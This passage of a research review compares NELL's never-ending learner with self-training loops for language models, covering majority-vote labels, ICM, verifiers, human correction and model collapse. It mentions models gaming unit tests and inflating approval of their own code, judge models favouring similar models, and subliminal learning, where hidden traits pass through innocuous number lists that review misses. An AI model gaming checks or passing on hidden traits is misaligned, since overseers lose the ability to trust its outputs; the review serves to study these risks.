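The 64 solutions in a majority vote are even less independent than NELL's modules were, since they all come from one model. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the errors of a vote into those caused by too few samples and those that would remain however many samples the model produced. Their training method limits the harm from the first kind, and it matched or beat the strongest rival in 24 of 30 tests. They conclude that the second kind generally cannot be identified without outside supervision, a limitation that Platanios's method for estimating error rates shared.

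NELL's early beliefs stayed in place until a person removed them, whereas a model that votes again on every pass can change its labels. It can replace a wrong label with a right one, and the gains beyond the original vote suggest that this often happens early in training. It can also replace right labels with wrong ones, as it did on DAPO. Storing the labels, much as NELL kept its beliefs, made training safer there.

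Errors in a language model can also spread between questions, because training on one question changes the parameters used to answer all the others. In NELL, by contrast, the category for card games could drift while the one for record labels stayed accurate. Sharing parameters can help, as it did with the 32 wrongly labelled problems, but it also means that a collapse can affect every question at once, including those the model used to answer correctly.

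## Whether coupling constraints work for language models

NELL could look up its beliefs and check whether they conflicted. A language model has no list of beliefs, so researchers who want to constrain one have to ask it questions, treat the answers as its beliefs, and change either the answers or the model. They have built counterparts to most of NELL's constraints this way, and have added verifiers, which bring in information from outside the model.

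| Constraint in NELL | Counterpart for a language model | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion, subset rules, type checks | Training the model to answer in line with written rules | The rules and some true facts |
| Mutual exclusion between two candidates | Letting only one of two conflicting answers count as true | A way to recognise a conflict |
| Agreement between views | Labels from a reworded question, a slower copy of the model or a different model | Sometimes a second model |
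| No automatic equivalent | A verifier, such as a proof checker | The verifier |

### Training on written rules

The early work corrected a language model's answers without changing the model. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner and colleagues (2021) cite NELL's first architecture paper and follow a similar plan, storing the model's yes-or-no answers in an external memory. Their earlier draft, *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (2021), describes two repairs. A constraint solver flipped answers that clashed badly with others, and a feedback step asked the model the question again with related beliefs in the prompt. Because neither repair updated the model, it would make the same mistakes again without the memory.

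Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, moved the rules into training. They had found that Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one. It also accepted that an albatross is a virus.

Take the rule "if a daffodil is a flower, then a daffodil is mortal". Let p₁ be the probability that the model says a daffodil is a flower, and p₂ the probability that it says a daffodil is mortal. The answers break the rule only if the first is yes and the second is no, so training minimises

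loss = −log(1 − p₁(1 − p₂))

The probabilities in this table are invented. The last column gives the probability that both statements come out true.

| Flower (p₁) | Mortal (p₂) | Rule holds | Loss | Both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The model in the last row satisfies the rule best because it no longer treats "a daffodil is a flower" as true. A rule alone doesn't determine which of two conflicting statements the model should reject, so Calanzone and colleagues combined rules with known facts. If a person has supplied "a daffodil is a flower" as a fact, the model must treat both statements as true, and the second row scores highest by a wide margin.

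They tested this on the BeliefBank data with a question-answering model of 770 million parameters. The training facts came from a set of 1,072 facts about seven things, and the test covered 12,636 facts about 85 things. The factual score combines precision and recall, and the last column is the share of rules the model obeyed, out of those whose first half it believed.

| Training | Factual score | Rules obeyed |
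|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with an external solver correcting the answers | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Some of the facts, no rules | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| The same facts with rules | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 75% of all the training facts, no rules | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 75% of all the training facts with rules | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The score collapsed to 0.03 because about nine in ten of the facts were false statements, so the model learned to label nearly everything false. The rules prevented this, but they added nothing once the model had been trained on most of the facts. They therefore acted as a substitute for labels, much as mutual exclusion did in NELL.

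The constraints also did little about errors they didn't cover. When Calanzone and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on if-then rules alone, its factual score rose from 0.27 to 0.98, but its consistency on negation fell from 0.34 to 0.01. The model now gave the same answer to almost every statement and its opposite. Adding negation rules raised consistency on negation to 0.82 but lowered the factual score to 0.75. NELL had a similar gap in its list of countries, since it had no category for continents that could have excluded North Africa.

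So written rules do carry over to language models, but someone still has to know them in advance and get them right. Calanzone and colleagues warn that training on wrong rules can damage both consistency and fluency. They ran a single training session on facts that people had supplied. Nobody in this work let the model add its own facts and train again, so it is still unknown whether rules would slow drift in a language model as they did in NELL's text learner.

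### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), a method with almost no written rules. ICM labels a whole list of claims as true or false using only a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text and had no further training. The claims might be proposed solutions to maths problems, or statements that one answer is better than another.

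The method looks for labels that the model can predict from each other. Hide one label, show the model the other claims with their labels as worked examples, and read off the probability it gives to the hidden label. Doing this for every label and adding the logarithms gives the mutual-predictability score:

P = Σ log(probability of label i, given all the other labelled claims)

The score is high when all the labels follow a single idea that the model can pick up from the examples. Unfortunately, labelling everything "true" is also a single idea. Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a count of logical conflicts, I. Two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be right, and A can't be better than B while B is better than A. The total score is

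U = α × P − I

where α sets the balance and usually starts at 50.

The following example adapts one of theirs, with invented probabilities. Its four claims are that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests, and the reverse of each.

| Labelling | Probability of each hidden label | α × P | I | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensible claims true, both reversals false | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
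| One sensible claim and one reversal true | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| All four true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

(The formula counts each conflicting pair in both orders, so I is 4.) Mutual predictability easily rules out the muddled labelling in the second row. But the absurd one in the third row still scores best, because the penalty is small compared with α × P. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when maximising U alone left many conflicts. When two labels conflict, their program therefore tries every consistent combination for the pair and keeps the one with the highest U.

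Trying every possible labelling of 2,560 claims is out of the question, so the program searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. It repairs any conflicts and recalculates U.
4. If U has risen, it keeps the change. If U has changed by a negative amount Δ, it keeps the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

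The number T starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the start, the program has a 61 per cent chance of accepting a change that lowers U by 5. That chance is much smaller later, so the program can explore early without discarding good labels at the end. It can also revise old labels, whereas NELL in 2010 could not reverse a promotion. This limits the harm from a bad start. When the program began with eight wrong labels, accuracy on one test fell only moderately.

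### Results against human labels

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the ICM labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels. They used four tests. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems with right and wrong solutions, and TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions. In Alpaca, the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two answers. The fourth test uses blog posts, and the task is to guess which of two authors is a man. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

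| Source of training labels | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca | Blog authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own correct labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – | 80.5 |
| One human annotator per example | – | – | 65.5 | – |
| GPT-4o, by majority of ten answers | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 | 77.0 |
| ICM | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 | 79.7 |

ICM nearly matched the correct labels wherever those existed. On the blog posts, it was far more accurate than the human annotators, who scored about 60 per cent. The researchers thought the results were too good to be true, so they checked that no labels had leaked in. They ran the program on a file without labels and had a colleague reproduce the work with separate code.

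They also made a set of labels as accurate as ICM's but with the errors placed at random, and put each set in the model's prompt as examples. The ICM labels worked better, which they explain by saying that ICM's labels fit the model's existing concept of the task. That helps accuracy on these tests, but it also means that the remaining mistakes fit that concept, which makes them dangerous for a system that trains repeatedly.

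The importance of the consistency rule depended on the task. Without it, the search almost always gave every Alpaca example the same label. This seldom happened on TruthfulQA, where results got only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance and that the rule mainly prevents occasional severe failures.

In their largest test, they used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model (a model that scores answers) on those labels, and then trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet to earn high scores. On average, it did as well as an assistant whose reward model had learned from Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. This is weaker evidence than the benchmarks with known answers, because a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, another Claude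 model, scored the assistants.

### What the model already finds salient

Wen and colleagues also built a test that ICM had to fail. They declared that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the program did no better than chance. Nothing in the pretrained model connects good poetry with the sun, and no amount of searching for coherent labels could reveal a taste that existed only in the researchers' heads. A NELL user with an odd idea of "city" could at least have expressed it through the seeds. (Anthropic lists a more practical limit too: the basic method can't handle long inputs, because the prompt has to hold many labelled examples.)

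Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why such methods work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability under the model:

log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ given a₁) + log P(a₃ given a₁ and a₂) + …

ICM does something similar, but makes every label depend on all the others, not just earlier ones. They argue that the pretrained model contained the supervision from the start. They prove a worst-case bound on accuracy that is tightest when the model's probabilities are close to those of the process that produces the true answers. If pretraining has given a model consistent but false beliefs, coherent labels will reproduce them.

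It's less clear that ICM needs its elaborate score. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) built simpler versions of the method that leave out mutual predictability. One shows the model examples with random labels, which at least convey what the task is about. Another labels the data repeatedly and uses each round's labels as examples in the next, which is bootstrapping inside a prompt. The bootstrapped version produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with a fraction of the compute. It may still raise mutual predictability indirectly, so the result doesn't refute Wen and colleagues' explanation, but it does suggest that the benchmarks were easy for this kind of method. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect such techniques to draw out superhuman knowledge, since the techniques may fail where people hold salient,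 consistent beliefs that are wrong.

Several of the same researchers then made the tests harder by adding distractions to the GSM8K problems (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). When the prompt mentioned that some character agreed with one of the two solutions, picked at random, most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation lowered most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The more noticeable the distraction, the more often the methods labelled solutions by the distraction instead of by correctness.

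The methods did worse on political statements. Canavan and colleagues asked for labels of factual correctness, but nearly every method, including the bootstrapped one, returned labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no right answer, all the methods were roughly as confident about the opinions as about the maths. Combining several methods helped in some cases but solved none of these problems reliably.

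The experiments used only a bootstrapped stand-in for ICM that takes less compute, and they involved no fine-tuning. ICM itself might do better. But the mechanism is the same one that moved NELL's categories towards whatever the web repeats most, and I see nothing in ICM's score that would favour truth over a stronger pattern.

A weak form of mutual exclusion, one answer per question, therefore carries over to language models. It keeps the search away from useless labellings, and the model's own knowledge guides the choice among the rest. Wen and colleagues also label their data with a fixed pretrained model and fine-tune once, so wrong labels never alter the model that does the labelling. Their results therefore provide little evidence about a system that repeats the process for months.

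### Agreement with a reworded question or a slower copy

NELL's modules drew on different evidence about a name. A language model that checks its own answers has no other module to compare them with, and *Co-rewarding* describes two attempts to get a second view from the same model.

The first uses a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to rewrite each maths problem with a new setting and phrasing but the same answer. The model being trained answers each version eight times, and the majority answer to each version becomes the pseudo-label for the other. If the phrasing of one version misleads the model, the label from the other can correct the error.

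The other version takes labels from a teacher, a copy of the model that changes more slowly. After every training step, the program updates the teacher's numbers by

new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model

with α rising from 0.99 to 0.9999 over the run. A sudden bad habit in the current model therefore takes a long time to reach the labels.

This table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 problems from DAPO. Plain majority voting had collapsed on the same collection in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments.

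| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2 | 71.2 | 21.1 |
| Majority vote on the same question | 64.1 | 73.4 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote on the reworded question | 75.9 | 73.8 | 43.8 |
| Slow teacher | 91.9 | 77.8 | 48.5 |
| Slow teacher and rewording together | 90.5 | 79.2 | 49.0 |
| True answers | 85.1 | 83.6 | 52.9 |

Rewording did not prevent the collapse here, though it had kept training stable on MATH, an easier set of 7,500 problems. The researchers suspect that the MATH problems are easier to reword in varied ways. The method also fails if a model answers 1 to everything, because its answers to the original and reworded questions always match and earn the full reward.

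Training with the slow teacher stayed stable on every data set the researchers tried, but the teacher had to keep learning. When they froze it, the accuracy of its labels stayed flat, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on those labels reached 88.4 per cent on GSM8K, compared with 94.0 per cent when the teacher kept learning. Freezing the teacher protects it from new errors, as storing the labels did for Shafayat and colleagues, but also prevents it from improving.

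None of these runs went beyond about 330 steps. Plain majority voting had already collapsed by then, so the teacher helped, but other methods have lasted several hundred steps longer before failing. Using the update formula, I calculate that the original model still makes up about a fifth of the teacher after 300 steps. Much of the stability may come from that share, which would shrink in a longer run unless α stayed very close to 1.

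Agreement between views carries over only partly to language models. The teacher weakens the feedback from errors to labels, which lowers b in the earlier model of compounding. But it doesn't supply the independent evidence that co-training theory requires, because it shares the original model's consistent errors.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

A second opinion from another company's model may be a limited check, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors.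 So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly, and a developer trains only on the answers that both models give. The 12 per cent in the last row is an invented figure for models that find the same questions hard.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer when both wrong | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
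|---|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 4% | 33% | 2.0% |
| Shared wrong answers | 4% | 60% | 3.6% |
| Shared wrong answers and shared hard questions | 12% | 60% | 9.1% |

In the last row, agreement still usefully cuts the error rate, from 20 per cent to about 9. But the remaining errors are the ones both models accept, and a third model of the same sort would remove fewer of them than it would if its errors were independent of theirs.

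In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) studied how similarity between models affects their use as judges and teachers of each other. They measured similarity by how much the models' mistakes overlap, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. When one model trained on another's labels, the gains depended heavily on the two knowing different things. Models' mistakes also grew more alike as the models became more capable.

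NELL's classifiers also tended to fail together. Among language models, errors seem to overlap most between the models one would most want as a second opinion.

### How good a verifier has to be

A verifier can be far from perfect and still be useful, provided that it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The verifier keeps a share φ of the right answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Among the answers it keeps, the share that is right is

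(1 − p)φ ÷ [(1 − p)φ + pψ]

This is above one half as long as p is smaller than

p* = φ ÷ (φ + ψ)

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) uses p* to measure the quality of a verifier. Its theory concerns a simple two-way classifier whose labels contain random errors. With enough data, a classifier trained on the filtered labels learns the right rule if p, the share of labels that were wrong before filtering, is below p*, because the errors average out. It fails if p is above p*. The table assumes that 70 per cent of the answers are wrong.

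| Verifier | Right answers kept (φ) | Wrong answers kept (ψ) | p* | Right answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 60% | 39% |
| Good | 90% | 10% | 90% | 79% |
| Strict but error-free | 20% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last verifier rejects four fifths of the correct answers but is still the best of the four for training, if the model can produce enough attempts. In an arithmetic experiment, Feng and colleagues found that models trained on unverified output collapsed. With a verifier, the trained model outperformed the model that generated its data once p* reached about 0.6, roughly the value for the weak verifier in the table.

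This is encouraging, but it assumes that the verifier's errors are spread across different kinds of wrong answer. A verifier that accepts 10 per cent of wrong answers on average may accept all the wrong answers of one particular kind, as NELL's word-shape classifier accepted phrases ending in "layer". For that kind, ψ is 100 per cent and p* drops to 47 per cent. If the verifier is another language model, the results of Kim and colleagues suggest that it and the generator will often be wrong about the same kinds of answer.

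Over many rounds of filtered retraining, a model drifts toward its verifier's bias. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved for linear regression that such retraining can improve a model at first but eventually draws it to the verifier's "knowledge center". Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier prefers answers near 11, and the model starts at 8. If each round moves the model halfway to 11, it goes to 9.5, 10.25 and then 10.625, so it gets closer to the true value for two rounds and then moves away from it.

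| Round | Model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 9.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 10.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 10.91 | 0.91 |
| In the long run | 11.00 | 1.00 |

The model's estimate comes close to the true value before moving on to the verifier's mistaken one. It still ends up better than it began, but a model that had started at 10.2 would have got steadily worse under the same verifier. Yi and colleagues also found an improvement when they used a verifier while retraining an image generator on its own handwritten digits for 40 rounds. The digits stayed clear, but they degraded badly without a verifier.

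*Spend Wisely* (2025) reports a rise and fall of this kind in language models trained on synthetic data filtered by a reward model, when each round used the same amount of data. Using more data in each successive round mostly prevented the decline, though some decline still occurred after very long training. *Spend Wisely* does not establish the cause, so the verifier's bias is only one possible explanation.

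### Proofs, programs and ordinary prose

The strict verifier in the table exists in mathematics. A proof checker follows fixed rules, none of them learned from the model it checks, and barring bugs it rejects every invalid proof of the statement it is given. Even if a model fails 999 times out of 1,000, the one proof that passes is still a sound label. But the checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. It also doesn't promote variety, because it accepts the thousandth copy of an easy proof just as it accepts a new one.

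Unit tests are weaker because they cover only the cases that someone wrote down, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. A model trained to pass the tests may learn to do so without solving the task. Still, running a program gives evidence that doesn't come from a model, and a developer who finds a missing case can add a test for it.

Wen and colleagues point out that most tasks have no checkable reward of this sort. In an essay on the causes of a war, for example, a few claims exclude others, since a treaty or a general's death has only one date. One could write rules for such conflicts, as NELL's builders did. But the essay's quality depends mostly on what it leaves out, how much weight it gives to each cause and whether any true sentence misleads. No ontology lists which emphases exclude which, and two quite different essays can both be right, so the rule of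 one answer per question doesn't apply either.

Verifiers are the constraint that carries over best to language models, and for proofs they are much stronger than anything NELL had. For ordinary prose, the verifier has to be a person or another model, which shares blind spots with the model it checks.

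## Whether periodic human correction works for language models

Proof checkers can't check ordinary prose, so a developer training a language model on its own output may want people to make periodic corrections, as NELL's reviewers did every few weeks. People can add their own examples, label or remove bad items the model generated, or restore an earlier version of the model. NELL's reviewers mostly labelled and deleted items, while most research on generative models is about adding human data.

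### How much human data keeps a loop stable

Suppose a developer trains a model on a set of real items, generates λ new items for every real one, fine-tunes the model on both, and repeats with newly generated items each time. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that the model stays close to the best version it could reach if it starts near that version and

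λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the real data and the best model of its type, L measures how strongly such a gap affects training, and α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from its best version. If the best model matches the data perfectly, ε is 0 and the loop needs more than two real items for every generated one. If Lε/α is 1, the loop needs more than four. The same real items can be reused every time, so the theorem doesn't require new human data.

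Bertrand and colleagues tested this on image generators. Models that trained only on their own images always got worse. When real images were included, one generator stayed stable on small photographs even with half of its training images synthetic. On faces, it was stable only when λ was below about a half. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The theorem doesn't cover a model that starts far from its best version.

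Fresh human data can also repair a model that has already gone wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, considers a language model that trains in each round on a share s of fresh human text, with the rest coming from its latest version. If data are unlimited and the model fits them perfectly, then

error after t rounds = (1 − s)^t × initial error

When 10 per cent of the text in each round is fresh, 35 per cent of the error remains after ten rounds and 0.5 per cent after 50. When 1 per cent of the text is fresh, 61 per cent of the error remains after 50 rounds.

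The share of human text can vary between rounds. Under Hardt's formula, nine rounds without human text and a tenth with 65 per cent reduce the error as much as ten rounds with 10 per cent each, and they use about a third less human text. Periodic correction can therefore work if each correction uses enough human text. But the model keeps its full error for the first nine rounds, and the formula leaves out any new errors that training adds during those rounds.

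The share of human text can also shrink over time, though not too quickly. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on eventually remove the whole error, whereas shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave half of it permanently. Keeping all the old synthetic text limited random errors in the work of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, but it makes recovery much slower because the old mistakes stay in the training set. If 10 per cent of each new batch is human, the number of rounds has to grow about a thousandfold for the error to halve.

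Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues argue in *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) that earlier guarantees required too little human data. Those guarantees used straight-line distance to measure error, which can be tiny even when two models have no outputs in common. If one model spreads its probability evenly over half of n possible outputs and another spreads it evenly over the rest, the distance between them is 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 outputs.

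Marchi and colleagues used a measure that counts two such models as completely different for any n. Their guarantee reduces the error in proportion to 1/n only if the ratio of human to synthetic data grows faster than n^2.5. The older guarantee required a ratio proportional to n. With ten times as many outputs, the new ratio must be more than 300 times as high. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so no developer could reach the required ratio. The result shows that the older guarantee was weaker than it looked, but it doesn't show that a loop with less human data would fail.

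### Human examples in a self-questioning loop

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing NELL's approach on a language model. Its method, R-Few, adds human examples to R-Zero's loop, in which a Challenger writes problems and a Solver answers them. The examples are a random 1 or 5 per cent (about 2,300 or 11,600) of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions and answers from the web.

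Each time the Challenger writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five human examples as a guide. The Solver trains on both human and generated questions and earns extra reward for the human ones. The program keeps questions from either source that the Solver gets right in 30 to 70 per cent of its attempts.

The table gives average scores over nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Absolute Zero trains on programming tasks that a computer can check, SPICE takes its questions and answers from a large collection of documents, and General-Reasoner trains on all of WebInstruct.

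| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

R-Few beat R-Zero at both model sizes, and more human data helped. With the larger model, R-Few also beat General-Reasoner, but its lead came from two of the nine tests, AMC and GPQA-Diamond. General-Reasoner was slightly ahead over the other seven. SPICE did better than R-Few with the smaller model, which suggests that documents people wrote for other purposes can stabilize a self-training loop about as well as selected questions can.

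Yu and colleagues also measured drift in the generated questions. R-Zero's variety score, which counts distinct two-word sequences, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose again later, but only as the questions became much longer, and longer questions contain more distinct sequences. With R-Few, both variety and length stayed stable. Yu and colleagues don't report the share of pseudo-labels that were correct as training went on, which had fallen steadily in R-Zero.

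It is hard to tell what effect the human examples had. Yu and colleagues did not train a model on the 2,300 or 11,600 examples alone, so part of the gain may be what any model would learn from that many good answers. They also did not test using the examples only in the Challenger's prompts or only in the Solver's training. The Solver trained for only 100 steps, whereas other self-training methods appeared to work for several hundred before they collapsed.

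R-Few also differs from NELL's reviews in that people supplied their examples before the run began, and nobody looked at what the Challenger wrote. It is good evidence that a small amount of human data can steer a loop, but it provides little evidence about people correcting a loop's mistakes.

### When people fix or choose generated items

Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, extended the theorem of Bertrand and colleagues to loops in which something repairs the generated items before training. They describe the repair as a mixture:

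corrected output = (generated output + γ × ideal output) ÷ (1 + γ)

If γ is 0, nothing changes, and if γ is 1, half of the corrected material is ideal. The table shows how much of the model's error can remain after one round, ignoring sampling noise and assuming ε is 0. Where that figure is 100 per cent or more, the theorem gives no guarantee.

| Generated items per real item (λ) | No correction | γ = 1 |
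|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 150% | 75% |

Correction halves the remaining error in every round. It also raises the amount of synthetic data that the theorem allows, from one synthetic item for every two real ones to two for every three. However, the theorem assumes a corrector that knows the right answer. Gillman and colleagues rejected fixing mistakes by hand because modern data sets are too large. For their experiments on human movement they used a physics simulator, which kept the model from collapsing over 50 generations even with as many synthetic movements as real ones.

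A reviewer who checks only superficial qualities may not be enough to prevent decline. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned code-writing models on their own programs, 5,000 per round. They used fixed checks, such as whether a program compiles, in place of human reviewers. These checks kept the programs runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but the models ended up worse than they started in every version of the loop. When the model approved its own programs, its approval scores rose while the programs became less correct. The results may not apply to careful human review, since a programmer would catch mistakes that a compiler misses.

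People often choose the outputs they like instead of correcting errors, for example when they post the best of several generated pictures. According to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), this kind of selection pushes a model towards what the curators prefer.

An invented example shows how strong this force can be. A model's pictures are 10 per cent airplanes. For each new training picture, a person sees two and picks one, choosing an airplane over anything else two times out of three. If p is the current share of airplanes, the next share is

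p² + 2p(1 − p) × 2/3

The share rises to 13 per cent after one round, 34 per cent after five and 73 per cent after ten. The training set as a whole has drifted, even though every picture in it may be a good picture of its subject, in which case nobody has accepted an error.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports the same tendency in an image model, which produced more and more airplanes because they were the most preferred class. Adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model from curators who chose in bad faith. To prevent drift, reviewers therefore need a question with a right answer, such as "Is this a city?", which NELL's reviewers had for every entry.

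### Deleting an error from a model's weights

When NELL's reviewers deleted a belief, its modules stopped learning from it at the next retraining. A developer can delete a bad sentence from a language model's training set just as easily, but a model already trained on the sentence keeps what it learned from it. To remove that influence, the developer has to go back to a version saved before training on the sentence and retrain from there without it. This works only for errors that someone has found, and repeating a long training run is expensive.

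Restoring a saved version of a language model, or checkpoint, without retraining is quick, but it reverts every subject at once, so it discards everything useful the model has learned since. NELL's reviewers, by contrast, could return the category "emotion" to its state in an early round without changing "river".

*Silent Collapse* (Zhang, 2026) provides the closest evidence on when to correct a model. Zhang trained a small model on children's stories it had generated, took checkpoints from four generations, and tried the same three repairs on each. The weak repair used 0.5 per cent real text for 400 training steps, the medium one 2 per cent for 800, and the strong one 10 per cent for 1,600. The table gives perplexity on real stories after each repair.

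| Checkpoint | Weak repair | Medium repair | Strong repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 2 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 41.4 |
| Generation 4 | 57.3 | 45.2 | 36.9 |
| Generation 6 | 92.0 | 53.5 | 37.6 |
| Generation 8 | 123.9 | 61.3 | 38.8 |

With a weak repair, going back to generation 4 would have been much better than repairing generation 8, but with a strong repair the delay made almost no difference. The strong repair used about 80 times as much real text as the weak one, so acting early can greatly reduce the human data needed. These results come from a single run, and the repairs differ in length as well as in their share of real text.

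A developer also needs to know when to intervene, and ordinary test scores can be misleading. When Zhang trained GPT-2 on its own text, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles improved from 30.9 to 23.0 over two generations, even though its predictions were becoming less varied from the start. Perplexity then rose to 208 by the tenth generation. Mixing in 10 per cent real text in every generation kept the final perplexity at 29.7.

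Zhang's results don't show that well-timed intervention works better than steady intervention. On the children's stories, a controller that reduced the model's exposure to synthetic text when the model's predictions narrowed ended with a perplexity of 11.9. Constant exposure at the same average level did better, at 10.9, although Zhang could set that level only because the controller had already found it.

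Direct editing would be the closest equivalent to NELL's deletions. A developer would change the weights that produce a false statement, or train the model to unlearn it, and leave the rest alone. Neither Zhang nor Yu and colleagues tried this, so their experiments don't show whether an edit would last through further rounds of self-training. If the false statement is also in the generated training set, the next round could teach it again.

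### The scale of the review

At NELL's average of 1,467 human labels a month, people would need more than five months to check the 8,000 problems that R-Zero writes in one round. R-Few's Solver went through up to 51,200 questions in its short run, and checking that many would take almost three years.

Published collections of synthetic text are far larger. If stories in TinyStories average 200 tokens, the collection's 470 million tokens make up about 2.35 million stories, and checking them all at NELL's rate would take over 130 years. A story also takes longer to judge than a simple claim such as "Lisbon is a city."

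People can still estimate the overall error rate from a sample. If 10 per cent of a collection is wrong, 1,467 randomly chosen items are enough to estimate that share to within about 1.5 percentage points, however large the collection is. A developer could therefore use a month of NELL's labelling to see whether the error rate was rising. Finding rare errors is much harder. If one story in 10,000 contains a particular false claim, a sample of 1,467 has only a 14 per cent chance of including any of the roughly 235 stories that contain it.

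The same number of human labels corrects more errors when people apply them to whatever produces the errors, as NELL's reviewers did when they rejected a rule. R-Few is roughly similar, because a person who changes the examples in the Challenger's prompt affects thousands of questions without reading them. When Yu and colleagues drew those examples from a single subject, such as physics or law, the model tended to improve most in that subject.

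### Traits that inspection misses

Reading the items may not be enough even for people with unlimited time. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated and extended the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

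Researchers told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random numbers. A filter removed any answer that wasn't a properly formatted list. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists and asked it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a control student on lists from a teacher that hadn't been told it loved an animal.

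For several animals, the student named the teacher's favourite much more often than the control did. The effects were largest for politicians. Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of answers after training on ordinary lists and in about 78 per cent after training on lists from a teacher that favoured him.

Shown one list of each kind, a simple classifier would tell them apart correctly about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A human reviewer would probably do no better, and would have no reason to reject any single list.

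A shared starting point helps to explain the effect. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. If the matrix J describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to reduce that difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. This direction never points away from Δ, because

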